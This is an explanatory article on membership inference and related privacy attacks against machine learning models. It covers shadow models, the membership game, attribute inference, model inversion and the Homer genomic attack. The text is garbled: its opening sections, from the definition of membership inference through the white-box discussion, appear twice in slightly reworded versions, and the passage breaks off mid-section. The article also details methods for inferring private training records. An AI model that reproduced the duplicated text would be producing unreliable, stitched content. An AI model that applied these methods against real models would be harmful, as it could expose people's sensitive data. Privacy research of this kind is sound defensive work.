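# Membership inference attacks on machine learning models, and privacy leakage as inference over a learned function

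## A trained model as a function of its training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt by someone with access to a machine learning model, but not to its training data, to find out whether a particular record was in that data. The record might be a patient's hospital file, a year of someone's purchases or a paragraph of text. The answer is often harmless, but it reveals private information when everyone in the dataset shares a sensitive trait. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

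Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace membership inference to work in genomics by Homer and colleagues, who used a dataset's published summary statistics to tell whether it contained a particular person's genome. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, then applied it to trained models. They attacked classifiers built by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing what kind of model either service used, and on several datasets they identified training records far more often than chance. Membership inference has since become the usual way to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

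### From dataset to function

A record is typically a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "dog". A training algorithm T takes a dataset D of such records and returns a function f = T(D), which maps any input to a prediction. The function under attack is called the target model. The records in D are its members, and all other records are non-members.

When f is a neural network, it has many adjustable values, called parameters. T first sets them at random. It then takes a small batch of records from D, measures how bad the current predictions on that batch are (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with further batches, usually going through the whole dataset many times. Every member of D therefore moves the parameters a little, and membership inference relies on the fact that non-members do not.

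Training on the same D does not always produce the same f. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a training algorithm as a "potentially randomized" function from datasets to parameters. The randomness comes from the starting parameters, the order of the batches and, for images, the random crops and flips that many recipes apply during training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy varied little, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but the networks classified one test image correctly in only 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Models of practically equal quality can therefore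 disagree about a single record, which matters because membership attacks target single records.

Language models show a similar mixture. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter model several times. The loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.008, and changing only the starting parameters, or only the data order, produced nearly as much variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training dynamics across fifty runs of small language models, apart from a few outliers. Models whose training follows a similar course can still differ in their outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The larger models' probabilities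 diverged early in training and later converged again, while the smaller models' probabilities never reconverged.

D is also random, because it is normally a sample from some larger population of patients, shoppers or documents. Another sample of the same size would have produced a different function, so an attacker who looks at f sees one draw from the many functions that T could have produced.

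### What a classifier returns for one record

A hypothetical classifier predicts from a hospital record which of three procedures the patient had. For one record, it computes raw scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0. A standard last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is about 23.80, so the output, called the prediction vector, is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042).

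If the patient had the first procedure, the confidence in the true label is 0.844. The cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of that confidence, so here it is −ln(0.844) = 0.17. If the patient had the third procedure instead, the confidence in the true label would be 0.042 and the loss would be 3.17.

Now suppose that the record was a member, and that training reduced its loss until the confidence reached 0.99. The loss would be 0.01, lower by a factor of 17 than at a confidence of 0.844. Accuracy would be the same, because the model predicts the correct procedure at both confidence levels.

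The generalization gap is the average difference between a model's performance on members and on fresh data, and a large gap is called overfitting. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines the gap as the expected loss on fresh records from the population minus the expected loss on the training records. Many papers use accuracy instead. One of the Google-built models that Shokri and colleagues attacked had a large accuracy gap. It sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles with 99.9% accuracy on its training records and about 66% on others. Another, which predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, had almost no gap, with 84.8% accuracy on its training records and 84.2% on others.

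Models with similar gaps between training and test accuracy can have very different gaps in loss. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 models that scored 99.94% on training images and 93.63% on test images, a gap of 6.3 points. The average loss was 0.0032 on the training images and 0.2272 on the test images, 71 times as high. With stronger measures against overfitting, the accuracy gap shrank only to 4.7 points, but the test loss fell to 1.9 times the training loss. An attacker who can see confidence values can therefore learn much more about membership from the first set of models.

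### What the attacker can see

With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs to the target model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it, like a customer who pays to use a model through an online service. How much the customer learns depends on whether the service returns the whole prediction vector, the top few probabilities, or only a label. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's parameters, for example by inspecting a model that runs on their own device. In *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy definitions, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) also describe grey-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the target model's architecture or the public model from which its owner started.

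White-box access is never worse than black-box access for an attacker, who can ignore the parameters and just run the model. Researchers disagree about whether it is any better. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived an optimal attack that depends only on the loss, and concluded that black-box attacks are as good as white-box ones. Their proof needs an assumption about T, namely that the probability of ending up with a given set of parameters depends only on their training loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that this is false for networks trained in practice, with steps of finite size. In their derivation, the probability also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss, which an attacker can compute only from the parameters. An attack that used this information beat the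 best earlier ones in simple settings.

Suri and colleagues seem to me to be right on the theoretical point, so even if a black-box attack performs poorly, someone with the model's parameters might still learn more.

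## A trained model as a function of its training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who has access to a machine learning model but not to its training data tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. The record might be a patient's hospital file, a year of someone's purchases or a paragraph of text. Often the answer is harmless, but it matters when the records in the dataset have a trait in common. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training set also learns that the person has the disease.

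*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces membership inference to work in genomics by Homer and colleagues, who used a dataset's published summary statistics to tell whether it contained a particular person's genome. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) then applied the idea to trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked classifiers built by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing what kind of model either service used, and on several datasets they identified training records far more often than chance. The attack has since become the usual way to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

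### From dataset to function

A record is typically an input x, such as a photograph, paired with a label y, such as "dog". A training algorithm T takes a dataset D of such records and returns a function f = T(D), which maps any input to a prediction. The target model is the function under attack. The records in D are its members, and all other records are non-members.

For a neural network, f contains a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. T first sets them at random. It then takes a small batch of records from D, measures how bad the current predictions on that batch are (the loss), and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this batch by batch, usually going through the whole dataset many times. Membership inference relies on the fact that every member moves the parameters a little during this process and only members do.

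Training on the same D does not always produce the same f. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a training algorithm as a "potentially randomized" function from datasets to parameters. The randomness comes from the starting parameters, the order of the batches and, for images, the random crops and flips that many recipes apply during training. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Overall accuracy varied little, averaging 94.42% with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but the networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Models with nearly the same overall accuracy can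 thus disagree about a single record, which matters for membership attacks because they try to determine whether a single record was in the training data.

Language models show a similar mixture. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across repeated training runs. Changing only the starting parameters, or only the data order, produced nearly as much variation. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of small language models, reports highly consistent training dynamics apart from some outliers. Models can train similarly and still produce different outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assign to the next token (a word or piece of a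 word). These probabilities diverged during one phase of training, then converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones.

D is also random, since it is normally a sample from a larger population of patients, shoppers or documents. A different sample of the same size would have given a different function. An attacker who looks at f sees one draw from the many functions that T could have produced.

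### What a classifier returns for one record

A hypothetical classifier reads a hospital record and predicts which of three procedures the patient had. For one record, it computes raw scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The softmax, a standard last step, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The results are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to about 23.80, so the output, called the prediction vector, is (0.844, 0.114, 0.042).

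If the patient had the first procedure, the confidence in the true label is 0.844. The cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of that confidence, so here it is −ln(0.844) = 0.17. If the true label were the third procedure, the confidence in it would be 0.042 and the loss would be 3.17.

Now suppose the record was a member, and training lowered its loss until the confidence reached 0.99. The model predicts the correct procedure at both 0.844 and 0.99, so accuracy is the same, but the loss is lower by a factor of 17, at 0.01.

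The generalization gap is the average difference between a model's performance on its members and on fresh data, and a large gap is usually called overfitting. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define the gap as the expected loss on fresh records from the population minus the expected loss on the training records. Many papers use accuracy instead. One of the Google-built models that Shokri and colleagues attacked had a large gap. It sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles with 99.9% accuracy on its training records and about 66% on others. Another, which predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, had almost no gap, with 84.8% accuracy on its training records and 84.2% on others.

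Models with similar gaps between training and test accuracy can still differ widely in the ratio of test loss to training loss, though. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 models that scored 99.94% on training images and 93.63% on test images. The models' average loss was 0.0032 on the training images and 0.2272 on the test images, 71 times as high. Stronger measures against overfitting shrank the accuracy gap only from 6.3 points to 4.7, but reduced the ratio of the losses to 1.9. An attacker who can read confidence values gets far more information about membership from the models with the 71-fold ratio.

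### What the attacker can see

With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs to the target model and read its outputs but cannot inspect the model itself. A customer who pays to use a model through an online service has this kind of access. How much the customer learns depends on whether the service returns the whole prediction vector, the top few probabilities, or only a label. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters, as may happen when a company ships a model to its customers' devices. *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy definitions (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), also describes grey-box cases between these two, where the attacker knows, for example, the target model's architecture or the public model from which its owner started.

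White-box access is at least as useful to an attacker as black-box access, because the attacker can always ignore the parameters and just run the model. Researchers have disagreed about whether it is more useful. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived an optimal attack that depends only on the loss, and concluded that black-box attacks are as good as white-box ones. Their proof assumes that the probability of T producing a given set of parameters depends only on the training loss of those parameters. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object that this assumption doesn't match how networks are trained in practice, with steps of finite size. In their derivation, the probability also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss, which an attacker computes from the parameters. Their attack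 using this information outperformed the best earlier attacks in simple settings.

Suri and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument, so a weak black-box result sets no upper limit on what someone with the parameters could learn. Most research still uses black-box attacks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) gives the common reasons: real attackers seldom have the parameters, and an attack using only the loss already achieves most of the possible performance.

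### Scoring an attack

Most attacks give each record a score and classify the record as a member if its score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence in the true label. Here are ten invented records, five of them members, with a threshold of 0.90.

| Record | In D? | Confidence | Loss | Attack's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | member |
| 2 | no | 0.98 | 0.02 | member |
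| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.03 | member |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | member |
| 5 | no | 0.85 | 0.16 | non-member |
| 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 | non-member |
| 7 | no | 0.70 | 0.36 | non-member |
| 8 | yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | non-member |
| 9 | no | 0.40 | 0.92 | non-member |
| 10 | no | 0.10 | 2.30 | non-member |

The attack identifies three of the five members, so its true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is 60%. It wrongly labels one of the five non-members as a member, so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Three of the four records it labels as members are members, so its precision is 75%. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases the number of missed members. At 0.985 the attack identifies only record 1 and has no false positives, while at 0.50 it identifies every member but also mislabels three non-members.

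The area under the curve (AUC) of TPR against FPR summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The table gives 25 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the member scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on π, the share of members among the records the attacker tries: precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). With π at one half, as in the table, this gives 75%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same error rates give a precision of 3%, so nearly all the records the attack labels as members are non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, prefer to report TPR and FPR because an outsider often has no idea what π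 is. They also distrust the AUC, since more than half of it can come from thresholds that no attacker would choose because they label most non-members as members.

### Reasoning backwards

Training produces the model f from the dataset D. The attacker has f, or can only query it, and wants to learn something about D. Statisticians face the same problem when they have only an estimate and want to reason about the sample it came from. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of five employees, $42,000. Someone who knows four of the salaries can calculate the fifth. Without knowing any of them, an attacker can't recover the list, because countless lists have that average, but can still test a guess. For example, a salary of $500,000 can't be in the sample, because all five salaries total $210,000.

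A neural network summarizes its training data in far more detail than an average does, and an attacker can sometimes recover the whole dataset from it. But as with an average, different datasets can produce the same result. One method of reconstruction searches for candidate records that would account for the trained parameters. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) explains that this search generally has no unique answer when the network has fewer than k(d + 1) parameters, where k is the number of candidates and d is the number of values in each. For 1,000 candidate images of CIFAR-10's size, with 3,072 values each, that threshold is about 3.1 million parameters. Even a larger network may not be enough. The experiments in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) indicate that reconstruction gets much worse the less the attacker already knows about the kind of data involved.

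In membership inference, the attacker has a complete record and tries to determine only whether it was in the training data D. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the record was a member, given the trained model f, are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of f's probability if D contained the record to its probability if D did not. If that ratio is 6, the probability of membership is 6/7, or about 86%, when half of all candidates are members, but just under 6% when one in a hundred is. No formula gives the ratio for a real network, so attackers commonly estimate it by training shadow models, which imitate the target model and whose training records they know.

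Because f is one draw, the conclusion about a given record can change when the owner trains again. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA, a strong attack that estimates this kind of ratio, in twelve rounds of training that differed only in their seeds. At a very strict threshold, the attack flagged 4,833 records in at least one round but only 367 (7.6%) in all twelve. Its ranking of records by vulnerability was much more stable, with a correlation of about 0.83 between rounds. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports results for 128 language models, each trained on a random half of a pool of about 17 million examples, so each example was a member for about 64 models. On average, the attack recognized a member 54% of the time, and its answer for the same example often changed between models.

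An attacker might want to know more about D than membership, but the terms for other kinds of inference are not settled. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, list papers that use "attribute inference", "property inference" and "model inversion" interchangeably. Salem and colleagues use "membership inference" to mean inferring whether a given record was in D. Attribute inference means inferring the missing field of a record that the attacker partly knows. Property inference means inferring a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of records that describe women.

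## What counts as a leak about one person

A model can reveal things about a person whose data was never in its training set. A measure of leakage therefore has to separate what the model reveals about the people in its training set from what it reveals about people in general. Membership inference does this. The argument for using it starts from an older, stricter standard that proved impossible to meet.

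### A standard no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database can't meet this standard in general. They illustrate the problem with a database of women's average heights by nationality. Suppose exact height is sensitive and someone has heard that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn little from the remark alone, but with the database they can work out her height, even if her own data isn't in it.

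The proof generalizes the example. Let r be a fact that the release reveals and nobody could have predicted, and let y be a secret, such as whether a certain patient has a disease. Both are coded as 0 or 1. Suppose someone who knows both values tells an attacker whether they are equal. If r was equally likely to be 0 or 1, this hint alone reveals nothing about y, but an attacker who also learns r from the release can work out y. Dwork and Naor extend the construction to longer secrets and to releases whose answers are only approximate because of added noise.

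The argument doesn't apply to a release that reveals nothing, but such a release would be useless. Dwork and Naor admit that the attacker in their proof is arguably contrived. They conclude that no useful release can rule out every disclosure regardless of what else people know, not that protecting privacy is hopeless. Encryption can offer a guarantee much like the one Dalenius wanted because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas the honest analyst and the attacker read the same statistics from a database.

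In machine learning, the standard would require a model to reveal no more about an input than people knew before running the model on it. Shokri and colleagues show how an ordinary model can break this rule without any contrived hint. In their example, training uncovers a strong correlation between people's visible features and their genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone who knows of the correlation can look at a stranger and infer something about the stranger's genome. The model's creator may not know that the stranger exists. Choosing different training data wouldn't protect the stranger either, because the correlation holds across the population and another sample would also have revealed it.

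### What taking part adds

Dwork (2011) makes the same point with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They rise whether or not Mary was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation.

An example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Suppose an insurer put Mary's risk of cancer at 5% before the study and 15% after it, and would have put it at 14.9% if the study had left her out. The study raised the estimate by ten percentage points, of which Mary's own record accounts for 0.1.

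A useful model reveals general facts that apply to people outside the training data as much as to people in it, so nobody can avoid them by withholding their own record. A person's risk from taking part is therefore the difference their record makes to the model. The argument for measuring leakage by membership is that membership inference tests for this difference. An attacker can tell from the model whether a record was in the training data only if the record changed how the model behaves, though the change may be harmless.

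General findings can harm people, as Mary's higher premiums show, and a measure that counts only the effect of her own record leaves out nearly all of her loss. Defenders of the measure usually accept this objection but reply that only suppressing the finding, not protecting Mary's data, could have prevented the loss. Dwork adds that the finding also helped Mary, who joined a program to quit smoking. If her premiums are unfair, the remedy is a rule about how insurers may use medical knowledge, which would protect Mary whether or not she had joined the study.

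I find the reply convincing for one person and less so for a group. Mary alone can't prevent the finding, but if most smokers had refused to take part, there might not have been one. Differential privacy, the guarantee that Dwork and Naor propose in place of Dalenius's standard, limits the effect of one person's data and gets weaker as the group gets larger. Dwork and Naor intend this, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. A community that expects a study's results to harm it can still have a good reason to stay out, and membership inference doesn't measure that harm.

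### A genome in pooled statistics

Sometimes the fact that a person's data is in a dataset is itself private. The best-known case is the genomic attack from which membership inference descends, which Homer, Szelinger and colleagues described in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008). They were working on a forensic method for telling whether a particular person's DNA is in a mixture from many people, and realized that it also worked on published medical research.

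A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease (the cases) with people who don't (the controls). It reports how common each genetic variant is in each group at several hundred thousand positions in the genome. Geneticists had assumed that no one could identify individual participants from these pooled frequencies.

Suppose a position has two variants, A and B. Everyone carries two copies, so the share of A in one person, Y, is 0, 0.5 or 1. The attacker compares Y with the frequency of A in the study group, M, and with its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, Pop:

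difference = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

The difference is positive if the person is closer to the study group than to the reference population. For example, a person might have two copies of A, so that Y = 1, at a position where Pop is 0.5. If this person joins 99 others whose average is 0.5, the group's frequency rises to 0.505, and the difference is 0.005. That is far too small to notice at one position, because M varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.035 in a group of 100. But over 10,000 such independent positions, the differences add up to 50, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 3.5.

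Homer and colleagues divide the average difference over all positions by its standard error to test whether the average is above zero. Comparing with the reference population removes what the person shares with everyone of similar ancestry, the same subtraction as in Mary's case.

Homer and colleagues simulated DNA mixtures using the genomes of 1,423 people and found that 25,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had contributed less than 1% of a mixture, with a p-value below one in a million. They also mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In every mixture of more than 40 people, including some of more than 200, they identified all the contributors they tested for without a false positive. In mixtures of two people, they got false positives for the contributors' close relatives, so an attacker can sometimes detect a person's presence using a parent's genome.

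On August 25, four days before the paper's publication date, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the pooled statistics of individual studies from its public databases. Researchers would now have to apply for access (NIH, 2008). The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew such data. According to the NIH fact sheet, an attacker would already need a profile of the person's genome covering at least 10,000 positions, and would learn only that the profile was in the dataset. If the person was in the case group, however, the attacker would also learn their diagnosis.

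Some researchers thought the restriction would do more damage than the attack. American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* reported concerns that the approval process would delay or prevent studies of disease. Ten years later, NIH restored unrestricted access for most of the studies it supports. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explains that pooled results had continued to appear in journals and other databases, and that NIH knew of no one who had matched a person to a study this way, except in research showing that it was possible. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence of safety, because an insurer who used the method would be unlikely to disclose it. The attack also requires the target's genome, which is a better reason to think the risk was small.

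NIH still allowed extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatizing traits. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) says that pooled genomic results typically should not need access controls. The draft also lists potential harm to a group as a reason to control access, separately from the risk that someone could identify a participant.

### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues turned the comparison between members and everyone else into a game with a score. It has four steps:

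1. Draw n records at random from a population to form the dataset D, and train the target model f = T(D).
2. Flip a fair coin.
3. If it lands heads, pick a record at random from D. If it lands tails, draw a new record from the population.
4. Give the attacker the record, access to f, the number n and a full description of the population. The attacker wins by guessing how the coin landed.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so Yeom and colleagues define the membership advantage as twice the probability of winning, minus one. Blind guessing then scores 0, and an attack that always wins scores 1. The advantage also equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An attack that catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members wins 70% of the time and has an advantage of 0.4.

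The attacker gets a full description of the population, so learning general facts from the model gives no advantage. The record alone gives none either, because D is a random sample, and a random record from D has exactly the same distribution as a new draw from the population. Whatever the record looks like, heads and tails remain equally likely until the attacker consults the model, so any advantage must come from the model.

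If the members and non-members came from different populations, an attacker could tell them apart without using the model. For example, if all the members were hospital patients and all the non-members were healthy volunteers, the attacker would only need to read the records.

A less obvious mistake is to draw the non-member from the population but exclude any record that is already in D, as Carlini and colleagues do in their version of the game. Salem and colleagues show the problem with an example that can be adapted to shopping records. Suppose half of all records in the population are identical, because those shoppers bought nothing, and the rest are spread evenly over many different baskets. A dataset of ten records almost certainly includes an empty basket, since the chance that it doesn't is 1 in 1,024. If it does include one, no non-member can be an empty basket. Without using the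 model, an attacker can then label every empty basket a member and everything else a non-member. This attack correctly identifies half of the members and almost never mislabels a non-member, which gives it an advantage above 0.499.

Yeom and colleagues avoid this by allowing the new draw to match a record in D by chance. Under this rule, even a perfect attacker sometimes loses, because a record drawn after tails can also be a member. This hardly ever happens with detailed records from a large population. Salem and colleagues count the choice between the two rules among the less important ones.

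A more serious limitation is that the game averages over everyone. Suppose a model completely exposes one of its 10,000 members and reveals nothing about the others. When the coin lands heads, the game has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the exposed person, so the best attacker's advantage is only about 0.0001, even though that person has been completely exposed. Salem and colleagues therefore describe versions in which the game tests one fixed record, or in which the attacker chooses the record. The second version measures the worst case, since an attacker can choose someone unusual. A person may also have contributed many records, such as every message they sent, and other versions test for the whole collection at once.

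### Guessing a missing field

One example of attribute inference involves a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's age, weight, genotype and other data. The attacker knows everything about a patient, including the dose the patient actually takes, except the genotype. The attacker runs the model once for each possible genotype and compares each prediction with the real dose. The attacker then picks the most likely genotype, based on how close each prediction is and how common each genotype is.

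This attack can work on patients who were never in the training data, so its success rate alone is weak evidence of leakage from members. Yeom and colleagues therefore use the same comparison as before. They flip a coin to decide whether to take a record from D or from the population, hide the record's sensitive field and let the attacker guess the hidden value. The attribute advantage is the attacker's success rate on members minus the success rate on new records.

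Suppose the attacker guesses the genotype correctly for 70% of members and 65% of other patients, while the best guess without the model is right 40% of the time. The attribute advantage is the difference between members and other patients, 0.05. Yeom and colleagues also consider a definition that compares members with the best guess without the model, which would give 0.30. They prefer the first definition because the second also counts general medical knowledge that the model has learned, which applies to members and other patients alike and accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 here.

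The preferred definition has odd consequences. If genotype has a very strong effect on the predicted dose, the attacker guesses almost everyone's genotype correctly and the advantage is close to zero. The advantage is also zero if genotype has no effect, because the model then doesn't help the attacker. In the simple case that Yeom and colleagues analyze, the advantage peaks between these extremes. An attacker can also raise the advantage by deliberately giving wrong answers for records that don't look like members. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it has already found a way to infer membership.

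They prove a general version of that last point, that any attribute advantage implies an equal membership advantage. A membership attacker can take a complete record, hide the sensitive field and have the attribute attacker guess it, then label the record a member if the guess is right and a non-member otherwise. With the rates above, this labels 70% of members and 65% of non-members as members, so the membership advantage is also 0.05. The theorem strengthens the case for membership as the basic measure, because if no attacker can gain a membership advantage, no attacker can guess members' missing fields better than other people's.

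The converse theorem is weaker. To turn a membership attack into an attribute attack, the attacker picks one of the m possible values at random, completes the record with it and runs the membership attack. If the attack labels the completed record a member, the attacker answers with that value, and otherwise gives no answer. The attribute advantage is then the membership advantage divided by m. For three genotypes and a membership attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30%, this method finds the right genotype for 20% of members and 10% of non-members. The advantage is 0.10, but guessing a genotype at random would be right 33% of the time. A positive advantage therefore doesn't mean that the attacker can fill in the field accurately.

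A more useful attack would try every value for the missing field and keep the one that makes the record look most like a member. Yeom and colleagues found that an attack of this kind can achieve a much higher advantage than the warfarin-style attack when the model's generalization gap is large. Zhao, Bhaskar and colleagues (2019), in *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models*, had little success with neural networks. One of their datasets recorded people's location check-ins as 467 yes-or-no features. Their membership attack had an AUC of 0.872 on ordinary members and non-members, but was close to guessing on non-members that differed from a member in only a few features. An attacker has to tell such records apart to fill in a missing field. When they hid 15 features and chose the completion with the highest confidence, it was wrong on about 6.5 of them on average,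 compared with 7.5 for coin flips. Their attack used only the model's highest confidence value and ignored the true label, so a better attack might infer more.

### Model inversion and extraction

The warfarin attack is also the standard example of model inversion. Yeom and colleagues use that term for any attribute inference in which the attacker knows everything but the sensitive field. Salem and colleagues report a distinction that is more useful here, in which attribute inference targets records from the training set and model inversion targets records from the population. A successful inversion may therefore expose someone whose data the model was never trained on, as in Shokri and colleagues' example of the stranger's genome. Salem and colleagues leave open whether that is a privacy risk, and recommend the inversion game to model owners who care about the privacy of the whole population.

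Shokri and colleagues also mention a kind of model inversion that recovers features typical of one of the model's classes. For a class of photographs, the result might be an image that combines features of many of them. This image isn't a training record, and it doesn't reveal whether any particular photograph was in the training set.

Extraction means getting a model to output its training data. Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record beforehand, and attribute inference requires most of it, but extraction requires neither. Salem and colleagues, who treat extraction as a form of data reconstruction, distinguish attacks that look for any training data from those that look for something specific. In a specific attack, the attacker might know that the data contains the phrase "the PIN is" followed by four digits, and try to recover the digits.

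Salem and colleagues prove that a model can resist attack in the basic membership game and still be vulnerable to reconstruction, even though recovering a whole record seems harder than recognizing one. In the basic membership game, the attacker knows only the population and is tested on a random record, whereas the attacker in their reconstruction game already has every training record except one. If the membership attacker has the same knowledge, resistance to membership inference does imply resistance to reconstruction.

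## How shadow models reveal membership

An attacker can see how the target model responds to a record, but a single response is hard to interpret. A confidence of 0.95 might be far higher than non-members usually get, or the model might be that confident about nearly every record. The attacker could compare the response with those for known members and non-members, but the model's owner keeps the training data secret. Shokri and colleagues instead used shadow models, whose members they knew. They learned how the shadow models' outputs on members differed from those on non-members, then looked for the same difference in the target's outputs.

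### The attack step by step

1. Collect or generate records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. Train k shadow models on parts of this data, in the same way as the owner trained the target. If a commercial service built the target, use the same service.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records from outside its training set. Label the first group of prediction vectors "in" and the second group "out".
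4. Sort the labeled vectors by the true class of the record, and train one attack model per class to tell "in" from "out".
5. Query the target with the record in question, and give its prediction vector to the attack model for the record's class.

The attack model is an ordinary binary classifier. Shokri and colleagues used either a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units or a model built by Google's service. The attack succeeded with the Google-built model, though they didn't know how that model worked.

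"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" kept the shadow models' data separate from the target's training data, though the shadow datasets could overlap with each other. This is the hardest case for the attacker, who would do better if the shadow data happened to include some of the target's training records. Adding shadow models gives the attack model more examples to learn from, but each one takes time or money to train.

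### Following one record

Suppose the target is the hospital classifier from the earlier example, with its three possible procedures. The attacker trains 20 shadow models, each on 1,000 records of similar patients, and sets aside another 1,000 records for each model. The attacker then queries each model on its own 2,000 records, which produces 40,000 prediction vectors in total, half labeled "in" and half "out".

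The attacker has the record of a patient who had the rare third procedure. The target's prediction vector for this patient is (0.02, 0.03, 0.95). The shadow models produced 500 very similar vectors for other patients who had the third procedure, and 450 of those are labeled "in". The attack model for the third procedure therefore estimates a 90% chance that the patient was a member, and classifies the record as "in".

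Suppose another patient had the first procedure, which is common and easy to predict, and the target's confidence in it is also 0.95. Shadow models often reach that confidence on such patients whether or not the patients were in their training data. Of 2,000 similar outputs, 1,100 are labeled "in", so the estimate is only 55%. A single attack model that looked only at the confidence in the true label would pool the two groups and give both patients 62%, which is too low for the earlier patient and too high for this one. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained a separate attack model for each class.

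Both estimates assume that half of all candidates are members, because half of the attacker's examples are.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) simplifies the method to a loss threshold for each class, with the attacker labeling a record a member if its loss is below the threshold for its class. The original attack models read the whole prediction vector, but the simplified rule shows a weakness in the method. It treats all records in a class alike, so a non-member that is very easy to classify looks just like a member. Carlini and colleagues found that when the attacker can tolerate very few false positives, the method does little better than a single loss threshold for all records.

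### Three sources of shadow data

An attacker may have real records from the same population, such as another hospital's patients. Shokri and colleagues also developed three methods for attackers without such records.

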